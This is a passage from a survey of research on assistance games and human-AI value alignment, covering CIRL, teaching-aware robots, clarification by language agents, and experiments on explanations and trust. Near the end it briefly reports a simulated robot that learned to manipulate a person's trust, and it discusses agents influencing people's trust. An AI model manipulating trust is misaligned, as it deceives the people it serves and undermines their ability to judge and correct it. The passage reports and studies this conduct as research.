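Only the person knows θ, but both players know the starting distribution. At each step, both see the state, act, and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected total reward.

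The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. The person still has a reason to teach, because a better-informed robot will earn more of the reward they share, and the robot has a reason to learn, because it cannot reliably earn that reward without knowing what it is.

### Why the best teaching depends on the robot's belief

Planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. CIRL is easier because the person has only one piece of private information, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem with a single decision-maker.

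The researchers imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule covering every possible θ, such as "push outwards if your weighting is clearance-first, otherwise do nothing". The person applies the rule to their true weighting, and the coordinator sees the resulting action and updates its belief about θ. The coordinator's task is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. The researchers prove that this POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

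There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's actions depend only on those two things and their own knowledge of θ. The person doesn't need to remember earlier pushes or demonstrations, because the robot's belief already contains everything relevant from them.

But people cannot see that belief. In the theory they can calculate it, because they know the starting probabilities, have seen every action, and agreed with the robot beforehand on how both would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such perfect coordination is infeasible with real people. Watching the robot is a poor substitute, as Merker and colleagues showed. A robot that shows its belief therefore gives people information that, in the theory, they could work out themselves.

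### Paperclips and staples

A small example from the same paper shows why a good teacher may choose an action that would otherwise be second best. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

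A person working alone would make two of whichever item they preferred. One of each is worth θ + (1 − θ) = 1, while two of the preferred item are worth more than 1 unless θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour takes two staples to mean that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. Two paperclips likewise lead to 90 paperclips, and one of each leads to 50 of each.

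A person who anticipates these responses can add up the reward from both turns.

| Person makes | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. If θ is 0.49, the person gets 1 from making one of each on their own turn, which is 0.02 less than they would get from two staples. But the total rises from 46.92 to 51, because the robot no longer makes 90 staples for someone who is nearly indifferent.

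If the robot knows that people teach this way, it should take one of each to mean that θ is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, rather than exactly 0.5. It still makes 50 of each, so neither player has a reason to change and the two policies are in equilibrium.

In the same example, the right lesson depends on the robot's belief about θ. If the robot already knew that θ was 0.49, it would make 50 of each whatever the person did, so the person should make two staples. A person who wrongly thinks the robot knows θ loses 4.08, while one who wrongly thinks it doesn't know loses only 0.02. A person who can't see the robot's belief is therefore safer teaching something it may already know. The loss from doing so is tiny in this game, but it may be much larger when the person has to guide a robot arm through another demonstration.

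In this example, teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because only 11% of people have a reason to change what they do. The example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best teaching, but measuring how much this matters requires other games.

### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a larger case in simulation. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the task, then the robot starts from a random position and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of three or ten features, each measuring closeness to a particular point. The robot estimates the weights with a standard reward-inference method that assumes the person is doing the task rather than teaching.

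An expert demonstrator goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there. The robot learns where that square is and little else. An instructive demonstrator instead chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, and φ_θ lists the average totals that the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward collected along the way. The second penalises a path that would give the robot the wrong impression, and η sets how much this matters. In the paper's illustration, the grid has two areas of high reward and the instructive path visits both, so the robot's estimate is much closer to the true reward function.

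The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to lower error in the learned reward on two measures (p < 0.0001 for all three). The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn, so these results show how much good teaching can achieve but don't measure how well people teach.

A follow-up varied how reliably the robot expected the person to choose the best path, the role β plays in the noisily rational model. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random choices, as with a β of 0, learns nothing from them, and if it expects the person always to choose the best path, the teacher cannot help it distinguish between weightings that share the same best path.

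### Interpreting actions as messages

In the navigation experiment, only the person adapted. The robot remained *literal*, interpreting actions as if the person were only doing the task. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) models both the person and the robot as adapting. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, and a *pragmatic* robot takes this into account when interpreting them.

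This threatens to go on forever, with the person reasoning about the robot's belief, the robot about the person's belief about its belief, and so on. Fisac and colleagues avoid the regress by looking for a pair of behaviours that fit each other. They keep the noisily rational model but replace the immediate reward with Q, the total that the team can expect after an action:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

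b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

b is the robot's belief before the person's action and b′ is its belief afterwards. The first line is pedagogic because Q includes the benefit of informing the robot. The second is pragmatic because the robot uses that model of the person to update its belief. Each line depends on the other, since Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action. The researchers solve them together, working backwards from the end of the task, and call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. They assume that the person can compute the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and they treat any mistakes in this as part of the noise in the person's choices.

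The test is a cooking game in which a person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the person does nothing. A literal robot doesn't work out that the person wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and switches to soup. The person's actions are identical in both cases, so the different outcomes come only from how the robot interprets them.

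Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the team would cook the right dish with four possible recipes.

| Reliability of the simulated person | Ordinary reward inference | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| No errors | 71% | 100% |

The equilibrium hardly helps when the person is unreliable, because a signal is useful only if people seldom send it by accident. These figures also assume that the person behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts.

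A game can have several equilibria. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or blue button to request a red or blue object. Matching the colours works, but so does pressing red for blue, if both players expect it. People tend to settle on the convention that seems more natural, but the equations do not determine which one that is. If the robot displayed how it had interpreted a button press, the person could notice a mismatch before the robot fetched the wrong object.

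### Planning for larger games

The coordinator's problem grows quickly because it has to consider every rule it could give the person. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player can add either ingredient or wait. Each rule assigns one of these three actions to every recipe, so with six recipes there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules. Combined with the robot's three actions, that makes 2,187 options at every step. In general, the number of options is |A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R|.

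*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to consider only the robot's three actions. A Bellman update is the step in planning that calculates the value of acting now from the value of what happens next. Because planning runs backwards from the end, the algorithm has already calculated how the robot would respond later to each of the person's actions. The person knows θ, so the algorithm can calculate their best action directly and ignore all the other rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is still optimal.

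| Number of recipes | Standard method (seconds) | New update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 |

The new update also works for people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on the values of their actions, as in the noisily rational model.

Malik and colleagues could now solve larger games and examine the solutions. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Someone who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. Adding bread would make more progress on a sandwich than waiting, but bread could also go with soup, so a person who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting serves only as a signal, and the robot understands it only because it knows that a person who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

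They also tested every combination of person and robot in a game with four recipes. The table gives the proportion of dishes that the team cooked correctly.

| Simulated person | Pragmatic robot, expects no errors | Pragmatic robot, expects some | Literal robot, expects no errors | Literal robot, expects some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaches, makes some errors | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
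| Only does the task, makes no errors | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Only does the task, makes some errors | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Most of the benefit came from the person's teaching. No robot did well without a teacher, and with one, a literal robot that expected no errors did as well as a pragmatic robot. A pragmatic robot is therefore valuable only to the extent that people teach through their actions. Malik and colleagues tested whether people do this only in a 12-person pilot study.

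### When a person cannot correct a literal robot

In the cooking games, a literal robot is less successful, but the person usually still has some influence. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case where the person has none. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, starting with the person. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1.

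Suppose the person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the low shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, because they could equally well have started at the top. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. It applies even when the robot assumes that the person never errs, so greater confidence in the person cannot raise it. With b = 0.25, the robot's belief in the low shape rises only to 0.40. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by adding a block at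 the side. Whenever b is below one third, both of the person's moves lead to the tall shape.

A pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by imagining a person who is helping a literal robot that sometimes errs, and working out which move that person would prefer. With b = 0.25 and a β of 1 for the imagined robot, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Person's move | If they want the low shape | If they want the tall shape |
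|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the low shape should now choose the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should choose the top. The two moves now signal different goals, even though a block at the side is a correct step towards either shape. When the real person puts a block at the side, the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape depends on how reliable it thinks the person is. Its belief is 0.40 if the person's β is 1, 0.86 if β is 5, and 0.99 if β is 10. As β rises further, the belief approaches certainty, whatever the robot believed at the start.

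The signal works only because the imagined robot makes mistakes. If it always chose what it thought best, it would build the tall shape after either move, and the person would have no reason to prefer one move over the other. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the difference between the two moves shrinks, and the real person has to be more reliable for the signal to work. When b is below one third, the required reliability grows exponentially.

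Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning is optimal for *action-separable* games, where each goal has signalling actions that no other goal shares and signalling does not reduce the reward. The proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. For these games, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, so a robot could do it during a task. The paperclip game does not qualify, because a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to send the right signal.

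The evidence is a proof and one computed example, with no human subjects. The person can only place a block at the side or on top, though in practice they could also remove a block, push the arm or say "no". If the robot announced its belief before placing the last block, a person who could reply would not need a hidden convention. A pragmatic robot may also lose its advantage by reading a signal into a move that the person did not intend as one.

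### Learning a convention together

Most of these solutions assume both players somehow arrive at the same equilibrium. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the players can learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action, responds, and then observes the reward they both receive.

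The researchers give each player a learning algorithm and prove that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems believed to be hard. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier.

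The person's algorithm seldom changes its policy, while the assistant's adapts quickly to whatever the person is doing. Each time the person changes policy, the pair may lose more reward while the assistant adjusts. This suggests that people should keep the meaning of a gesture stable while an assistant is learning it. But the guarantee applies only if people follow the prescribed algorithm and their preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover a person whose wishes change in response to the assistant.

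### An assistant for building houses

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small settings, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) attempted a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air. Only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of the house. Each correct change to the structure earns one point and each incorrect change loses one.

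Laidlaw and colleagues simplified the problem by training the assistant to respond as well as possible to a fixed model of the person, rather than looking for an equilibrium in which both sides adapt. Even so, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, largely failed. Early in training, the assistant didn't know the plan and mostly placed blocks wrongly, so it learned to build almost nothing.

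AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block the person wants at each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess, and trains itself to choose the actions that turn out best. In tests with simulated people and new houses, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO. The simulated person needed 158 actions with its help and 200 alone.

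The choice of human model greatly affected the results. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared the recordings with eight models of human behaviour. Models that chose actions mainly to maximise reward, including one close to the noisily rational model, predicted people's actions badly. These models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas people finished 25%. Assistants trained with them also performed worst. The most useful models combined imitation of the recorded people with some planning. The noisily rational model was poor at predicting hundreds of consecutive actions, though it may still describe a choice between two routes well enough.

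Laidlaw and colleagues then asked 16 people to build a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. One assistant was AssistanceZero. Another had learned to imitate an expert helper through supervised fine-tuning, a common step in training language models. The third was an experienced human player.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert | 1.7 |
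| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. It had learned, without being programmed to, that a broken block is evidence about the rest of the plan, just as a push on a robot arm is evidence about the rest of its route.

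But people could see the assistant's estimate only in the blocks it placed, so they had to wait for a mistake before they could correct it. The network already had a prediction for every position. The game showed people their own plan as translucent blocks, and showing the assistant's prediction in a similar way could have let them correct the height of the walls before it built them, though the study did not test this.

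### Requests in ordinary language

People who use a language-model assistant often have open-ended goals that change during the conversation, unlike the fixed plan of a Minecraft house. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing assistance games cannot represent such goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that existing methods for solving these games do not work when goals and actions are sentences.

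The REVOIR system keeps the structure of the game but plans only a step or so ahead. A language model writes several sentences describing what the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. These weighted sentences serve as the agent's belief. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better its next action would be with each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

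Choosing the question that most improves expected reward differs from choosing the one with the highest information gain. The coffee robot's expected reward is 0.60 if it takes the wide route without asking. If it first asks the person to choose between the short and wide routes, then takes whichever looks better, its expected reward is 0.66, so the question is worth about 0.06 on that trip. A question that would not change the route is worth nothing, even if the answer provides many bits of information.

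On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In a test of ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the agent after it had answered. REVOIR then often answered at once, because it could learn as much from a correction as from a reply to a question. Language models that reasoned without this calculation adapted less well, and generally asked for less clarification the more they reasoned.

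All the users in these tests were language models that knew the true intent and could check each answer against it. Real users may accept a result that looks right even though the agent has misunderstood them, as the person with the coffee robot did before the chair got in the way. The agent then learns nothing by acting first and waiting for a correction, but it could still expose the mistake by asking a question or stating what it has inferred.

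## A complete two-way protocol tested with people

Yuan and colleagues combined inference, explanation and correction in one system and tested it with people in the Scout Exploration Game. Three simulated robots propose routes, explain them, and revise their estimate of the person's goals after each reply. The researchers separately measured how well the robots estimated the person's goals and how well the person understood the robots.

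### The game

A human commander and three robot scouts have to find a safe path across a 20 × 20 tile map. The commander sees what is on a tile only after a scout has come near it. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold bricks. Progress on one goal often means less progress on another.

Each goal has a weight, and the four weights add up to 1. Before the game, the commander receives one of seven weightings at random. Four of these have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except gold. The scouts do not see the weighting and start with a weight of 0.25 for each goal. Each round has four steps.

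1. **Propose.** Each scout proposes a route, with or without an explanation.
2. **Answer.** The commander accepts or rejects each route separately.
3. **Update.** The scouts revise their shared estimate of the weights.
4. **Move.** If the commander accepted a scout's route, the scout follows it unless something unexpected blocks the way. Otherwise, the scout makes a new plan with the updated weights and sets off without asking again.

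Because of the last step, the commander cannot steer the scouts by rejecting routes until a good one comes up. The scouts have to learn the weights from little feedback. Participants played about 16 rounds on average, giving roughly 48 yes-or-no answers.

### Learning from an acceptance or a rejection

The scouts first take each answer literally. They assume that the commander is noisily rational and more likely to accept a route that serves the important goals:

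P(accept | w) = exp(β₁ × w · f_with) / (exp(β₁ × w · f_with) + exp(β₁ × w · f_without))

Here f_with lists the results that the scouts expect on the four goals from team plans that include the route, and f_without lists the results from plans that leave it out. The scouts then move the weights in the direction that makes the commander's answer more probable:

g = β₁ × (f_answer − f_expected)

w_new = w + η × g

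f_answer is f_with after an acceptance and f_without after a rejection. f_expected is the average of the two, weighted by how likely the scouts thought each answer was, so an answer they had confidently predicted changes little. The step size is η. With three routes, the scouts add up the three values of g, and they keep the weights positive with a sum of 1.

Suppose a route would gain 0.8 on bombs but lose 0.6 on time and 0.2 on gold. With equal weights, the gains and losses cancel, so the scouts estimate a probability of one half that the route will be accepted. If β₁ is 1 and η is 0.2, an acceptance raises the weight of bombs to 0.33 and lowers the weight of time to 0.19.

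The second update asks why the commander gave this answer and not another. People do this in conversation. If someone says they like warm coffee, the listener concludes that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said so. The scouts assume that the commander knows how a literal learner would update, and tends to choose the answers that would bring its weights closest to the true ones. They therefore compare the answers they received with every combination the commander could have given, which makes eight combinations for three routes:

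w_new = w + η × g(answer) + 2β₂η² × (g(answer) − average g)

The average covers all the combinations, each weighted by how likely a helpful commander would be to choose it. β₂ sets how reliably the scouts expect the commander to choose the most helpful combination. These probabilities depend on the true weights, which the scouts don't know, so the scouts use the result of the literal update instead. The example continues below with a β₂ of 2.

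| Estimate | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the literal update | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| After both updates | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A rejection would have moved the weights the opposite way. Since the commander chose not to send one, the scouts move the weights further in the direction of the first update. They are pragmatic in the sense used for assistance games, but they assume the commander is teaching a literal learner. This assumption avoids the endless regress and gives the scouts a formula they can apply during play.

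All participants in the scout game played with scouts that used both updates, so the experiment cannot show whether the second update helped. The study that introduced this update, *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), provides some evidence that it does. In that study, 20 university students taught a learner which squares on a 5 × 5 map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, the students saw the learner's current estimate and ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one square, and picked the arrow they thought would help most. Every student taught one learner that took the arrows literally and another that also considered the arrows the student had not picked. The second learner's estimates were more accurate and earned more reward (p < 0.01 for both).

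When the researchers replaced the students' choices with random ones, the second learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated the random arrows as deliberate choices. A commander who accepts routes carelessly could mislead the scouts in the same way.

### Choosing what to propose and how to explain it

The scouts always propose the plan that looks best under their current weights. Yuan and colleagues decided against choosing proposals by information gain because they expected the most informative ones, which the scouts are usually very unsure about, to make the scouts seem unreliable and obscure what they had learned. The current best plan is easier to interpret. For example, if all three routes ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see what the scouts have got wrong.

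The drawback is that the scouts learn little from an acceptance when the route suits many different weightings. Every group in the experiment received proposals chosen by the same rule, so the rule's effect on learning is unknown.

The scouts explain themselves by filling in sentence templates with the reasons for a plan and their current estimate of the weights. After each round, the commander rates how satisfactory the communication was. The system uses these ratings to track which kinds of explanation the commander currently prefers. It does this with a hidden Markov model, a standard method for estimating something that changes over time and can't be observed directly. The system also shortens messages the commander has already seen and emphasises important changes.

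The experiment compared three levels of detail:

- **Proposal only:** the route on the map and a sentence identifying it.
- **Brief explanation:** the main benefit as well, for example that the route is among the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time.
- **Full explanation:** the brief explanation plus the costs and how the scouts' weights are changing, for example that a scout wants to save more time at the expense of exploration and gold.

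### What the explanations changed

The participants were psychology students at two Californian universities. Every two rounds, they set four sliders to show what weights they thought the scouts were using. The scouts never saw these settings. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the scouts' estimate with the true weights, and to compare the participants' slider settings with the scouts' estimate. They analysed data from 135 people, 45 in each group.

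| Group | Final agreement between scouts' estimate and true weights (tau) | When people's reading of the scouts settled | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | About 0.2 | No improvement | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | About 0.4 | 75% of the game | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | About 0.5 | 50% of the game | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts' estimates settled after about a quarter of the game, or four rounds. The groups already differed by then (p < 0.001), and the differences lasted until the end. Since all the scouts learned the same way, the explanations must have worked by changing which routes people accepted and rejected.

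If no goals are tied, a tau of 0.2 means the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and a tau of 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The scouts were therefore still wrong about many pairs even with full explanations. How much this mattered is unclear, because tau counts every pair equally. Scouts that identified a dominant goal but reversed the other three would score 0, although their routes might suit the commander well.

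People who saw only proposals understood the scouts no better at the end than at the beginning (p = 0.776), even though they had watched the scouts choose and follow routes for about 15 rounds and the scouts' estimate had improved. This is stronger evidence than the 12-person study by Merker and colleagues that people struggle to infer an agent's objective from what it does. But the scouts chose their routes to complete the mission, whereas the teaching methods look for especially revealing examples.

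From halfway through the game, people estimated the scouts' weights clearly better with full explanations than with proposals alone (p < 0.001). They also did better with full explanations than with brief ones, but the evidence is weaker. The p-values at the three later checks were between 0.019 and 0.031, and a strict correction for three comparisons would put all of them above 0.05. The full explanations also described how the scouts' weights were changing, so people could partly read the answer instead of working it out. If an agent is meant to be corrected, this is a good reason for it to state its weights.

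Full explanations improved people's understanding, but the scouts learned no more accurately than with brief ones, and the game took 44% longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had no attention left for the extra detail, since they were also reading the map and following three scouts. Or people's feedback may have been too coarse. Someone who realised that the scouts were putting too much weight on gold could only accept or reject routes, and a brief explanation may have been enough for that. Sliders that changed the weights would have let people use what they had understood, but the sliders in the game only recorded their guesses.

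The brief explanations may have helped mainly by describing the routes. People can't easily tell which goals a route serves from a line on a partly hidden map. Once they know that a route saves time, for example, they can judge it against their own weights without knowing anything about the scouts' weights. This would explain why brief explanations improved the scouts' learning almost immediately, but improved people's understanding of the scouts only late in the game. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need to show one group only the consequences of each route and another group only the scouts' weights.

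*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that help a person steer with a joystick and infer which goal the person is aiming for. The inferred goal matched the true one more often with any kind of feedback about the robot's inference than with none, and richer feedback did not significantly improve on simpler feedback. The inferred goal also switched less often with feedback. These switches show how stable the robot's estimate was. The researchers treat them as a measure of corrective input, but a person could make many small corrections without causing a switch.

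### Limits of the experiment

The researchers excluded 32 of the 167 people who passed the entry test. Nineteen failed attention checks during the game. The other 13 had outlying alignment scores at some point: four in the proposal-only group, two in the brief group and seven in the full group. Excluding people for inattention is common, but alignment was the outcome the experiment was meant to measure. If the explanations confused the excluded people, the averages for those who remained are too favourable. The researchers have released the data, so others can check how much the exclusions matter.

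The scouts also had an easier problem than most agents would. They knew the four goals in advance, so they could not be missing a feature that the commander cared about. The true weights stayed the same throughout the game, and the commander could see them on the screen. Assigning the weights gave the researchers an exact standard for judging the scouts, but it meant that commanders never had to work out what they wanted or change their minds.

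People's own values are harder to check. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which a language model inferred the values of 20 participants, then showed them charts comparing its scores with their own ratings, along with its reasoning for each score. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. This shows that the explanations were persuasive, but not that they were accurate. The researchers also raise the possibility that AI could change how people see their own values. If a person adjusted their self-description to match the chart, the scores would agree even though the model had learned nothing.

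The scout experiment also did not test whether better alignment improved performance on the missions, which Yuan and colleagues leave to future work. Little other research fills these gaps. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, identifies two studies in which people explored parts of a system or interacted with it to assess alignment. One is the Sanneman and Shah study that separated feature alignment from policy alignment.

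Explanations made no significant difference to people's trust in the scouts. Participants rated their confidence in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. The scouts always reached the destination eventually, so they could not fail badly. The researchers think this may have given people enough reason to trust them with or without explanations.

### Adapting to a person's values and earning their trust

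Trust did change in experiments where the machine could give advice that people disagreed with. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which the person and the machine each have their own reward function and neither is the correct one. A participant guides a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town, some of which hide gunmen. At each site, a software agent recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the participant decides. Sending the robot takes about 15 seconds, but going in without it reduces the soldier's health if there is a gunman inside.

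The person and the agent can weigh health and time differently. The researchers compared three agents. The first assumes that the person shares its weights. The second learns the person's weights and uses them to predict their trust and behaviour, but bases its advice on its own weights. The third learns the person's weights and adopts them.

To learn the weights, the agent has to consider that people sometimes follow advice because they trust it. If the person's trust is t, the model gives the probability of following a recommendation as

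P(follow) = t + (1 − t) × q

where q is the probability that the person would have chosen the same action without advice, according to the noisily rational model. Trust rises after advice that turns out at least as well for the person as the alternative, and falls after advice that turns out worse.

Under this model, agreement is weak evidence of what a trusting person wants. Suppose the agent recommends the armoured robot and the person's trust is 0.8. Without advice, someone who puts health first would use the robot 90% of the time, and someone who puts time first would use it 10% of the time. With the recommendation, those probabilities rise to 98% and 82%. If the agent initially considers the two priorities equally likely, agreement raises the probability of health-first only to 54%, whereas a refusal lowers it to 10%. An agent that ignored trust would treat agreement as strong confirmation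 and could become confident in an estimate the person had never endorsed.

In the first of two experiments, with 30 people, the agents started from an estimate based on earlier participants, who mostly cared more about health. In the second, with 24 people, the agents started with no information about which weights were more likely.

| Starting estimate | Agent | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Team performance |
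|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Does not learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61.5 |
| Informed | Learns but keeps its own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60.3 |
| Informed | Adopts the person's weights | 0.72 | 36.0 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Does not learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Learns but keeps its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Adopts the person's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed start, people trusted the adaptive agent significantly more than either of the others, followed its advice more often and felt less frustrated. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), a smaller study by the same team with 12 people, also found the highest trust in the adaptive agent. With the informed start, adapting made no difference to trust, because the agents' weights were already close to most people's. People also said they would rely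 on the adaptive agent less than on the one that did not learn (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that its small adjustments may have made it harder to predict. An agent that changes its objective without telling the person could also become harder to predict, even when the change is an improvement.

Team performance, which combined the remaining health and time according to each person's stated preferences, did not differ significantly in either experiment. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the screen, which showed participants the estimated threat and the time each option would take. Participants could therefore usually decide for themselves, whatever the agent advised. The adaptive agent mostly recommended what they would have done anyway.

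The same paper reports simulations that vary how common threats are. When threats were rare, trust stayed high even if the person and the agent had very different weights. When threats were common, trust fell if the weights did not match. But matching weights did not guarantee trust. If the person and the agent were both extremely cautious, the agent kept recommending the armoured robot, which was sensible given the risk. The simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and at most sites the robot turned out to be unnecessary, so the agent seemed overcautious to someone with exactly the same values. Such a person might correct weights that were already right, unless the agent explained that its advice depended on the risk at the time and not on the outcome.

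The adaptive adviser gained people's trust without explaining its weights, so measuring trust is a poor substitute for testing whether a person understands an agent's objective.

An agent that models trust can also try to influence it. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that people's expectations and objectives change as they work with an agent, so the agent should estimate these changes and plan for them. For example, it might slow down to rebuild a person's confidence. They acknowledge that an agent could use this ability to manipulate people, but argue that agents influence people whether or not designers model this influence, and that modelling it makes safeguards possible.

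The risk has already appeared in simulation. In the paper on their 12-person study, Bhat and colleagues describe earlier work by Guo, Shi and Yang in which a robot learned to manipulate a simulated person's trust unless its reward function included a separate term for gaining trust. Bhat and colleagues report that their model of how people respond to advice removes this problem without the extra term if the person's and the agent's values are aligned. An agent that is still learning the person's weights does not yet meet that condition.

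## Preference summaries that users can read and edit

The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' game filled in sentence templates about four goals that the researchers had chosen, and the commander could only accept or reject a route. An agent that uses a language model can describe its estimate of a person's preferences in ordinary sentences, including preferences nobody listed in advance, and the person can correct it by editing the text. The coffee robot might write, "You want the cup kept away from the laptop, and you dislike speed." A user who doesn't mind speed can delete the second half.

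How an agent uses a preference summary determines whether deleting text from it has any effect. Some systems generate the summary from numerical weights and convert edits back into numbers. Others have a language model reread the summary each time it judges an option, or use the summary as a search query.

### Finding preferences that have names

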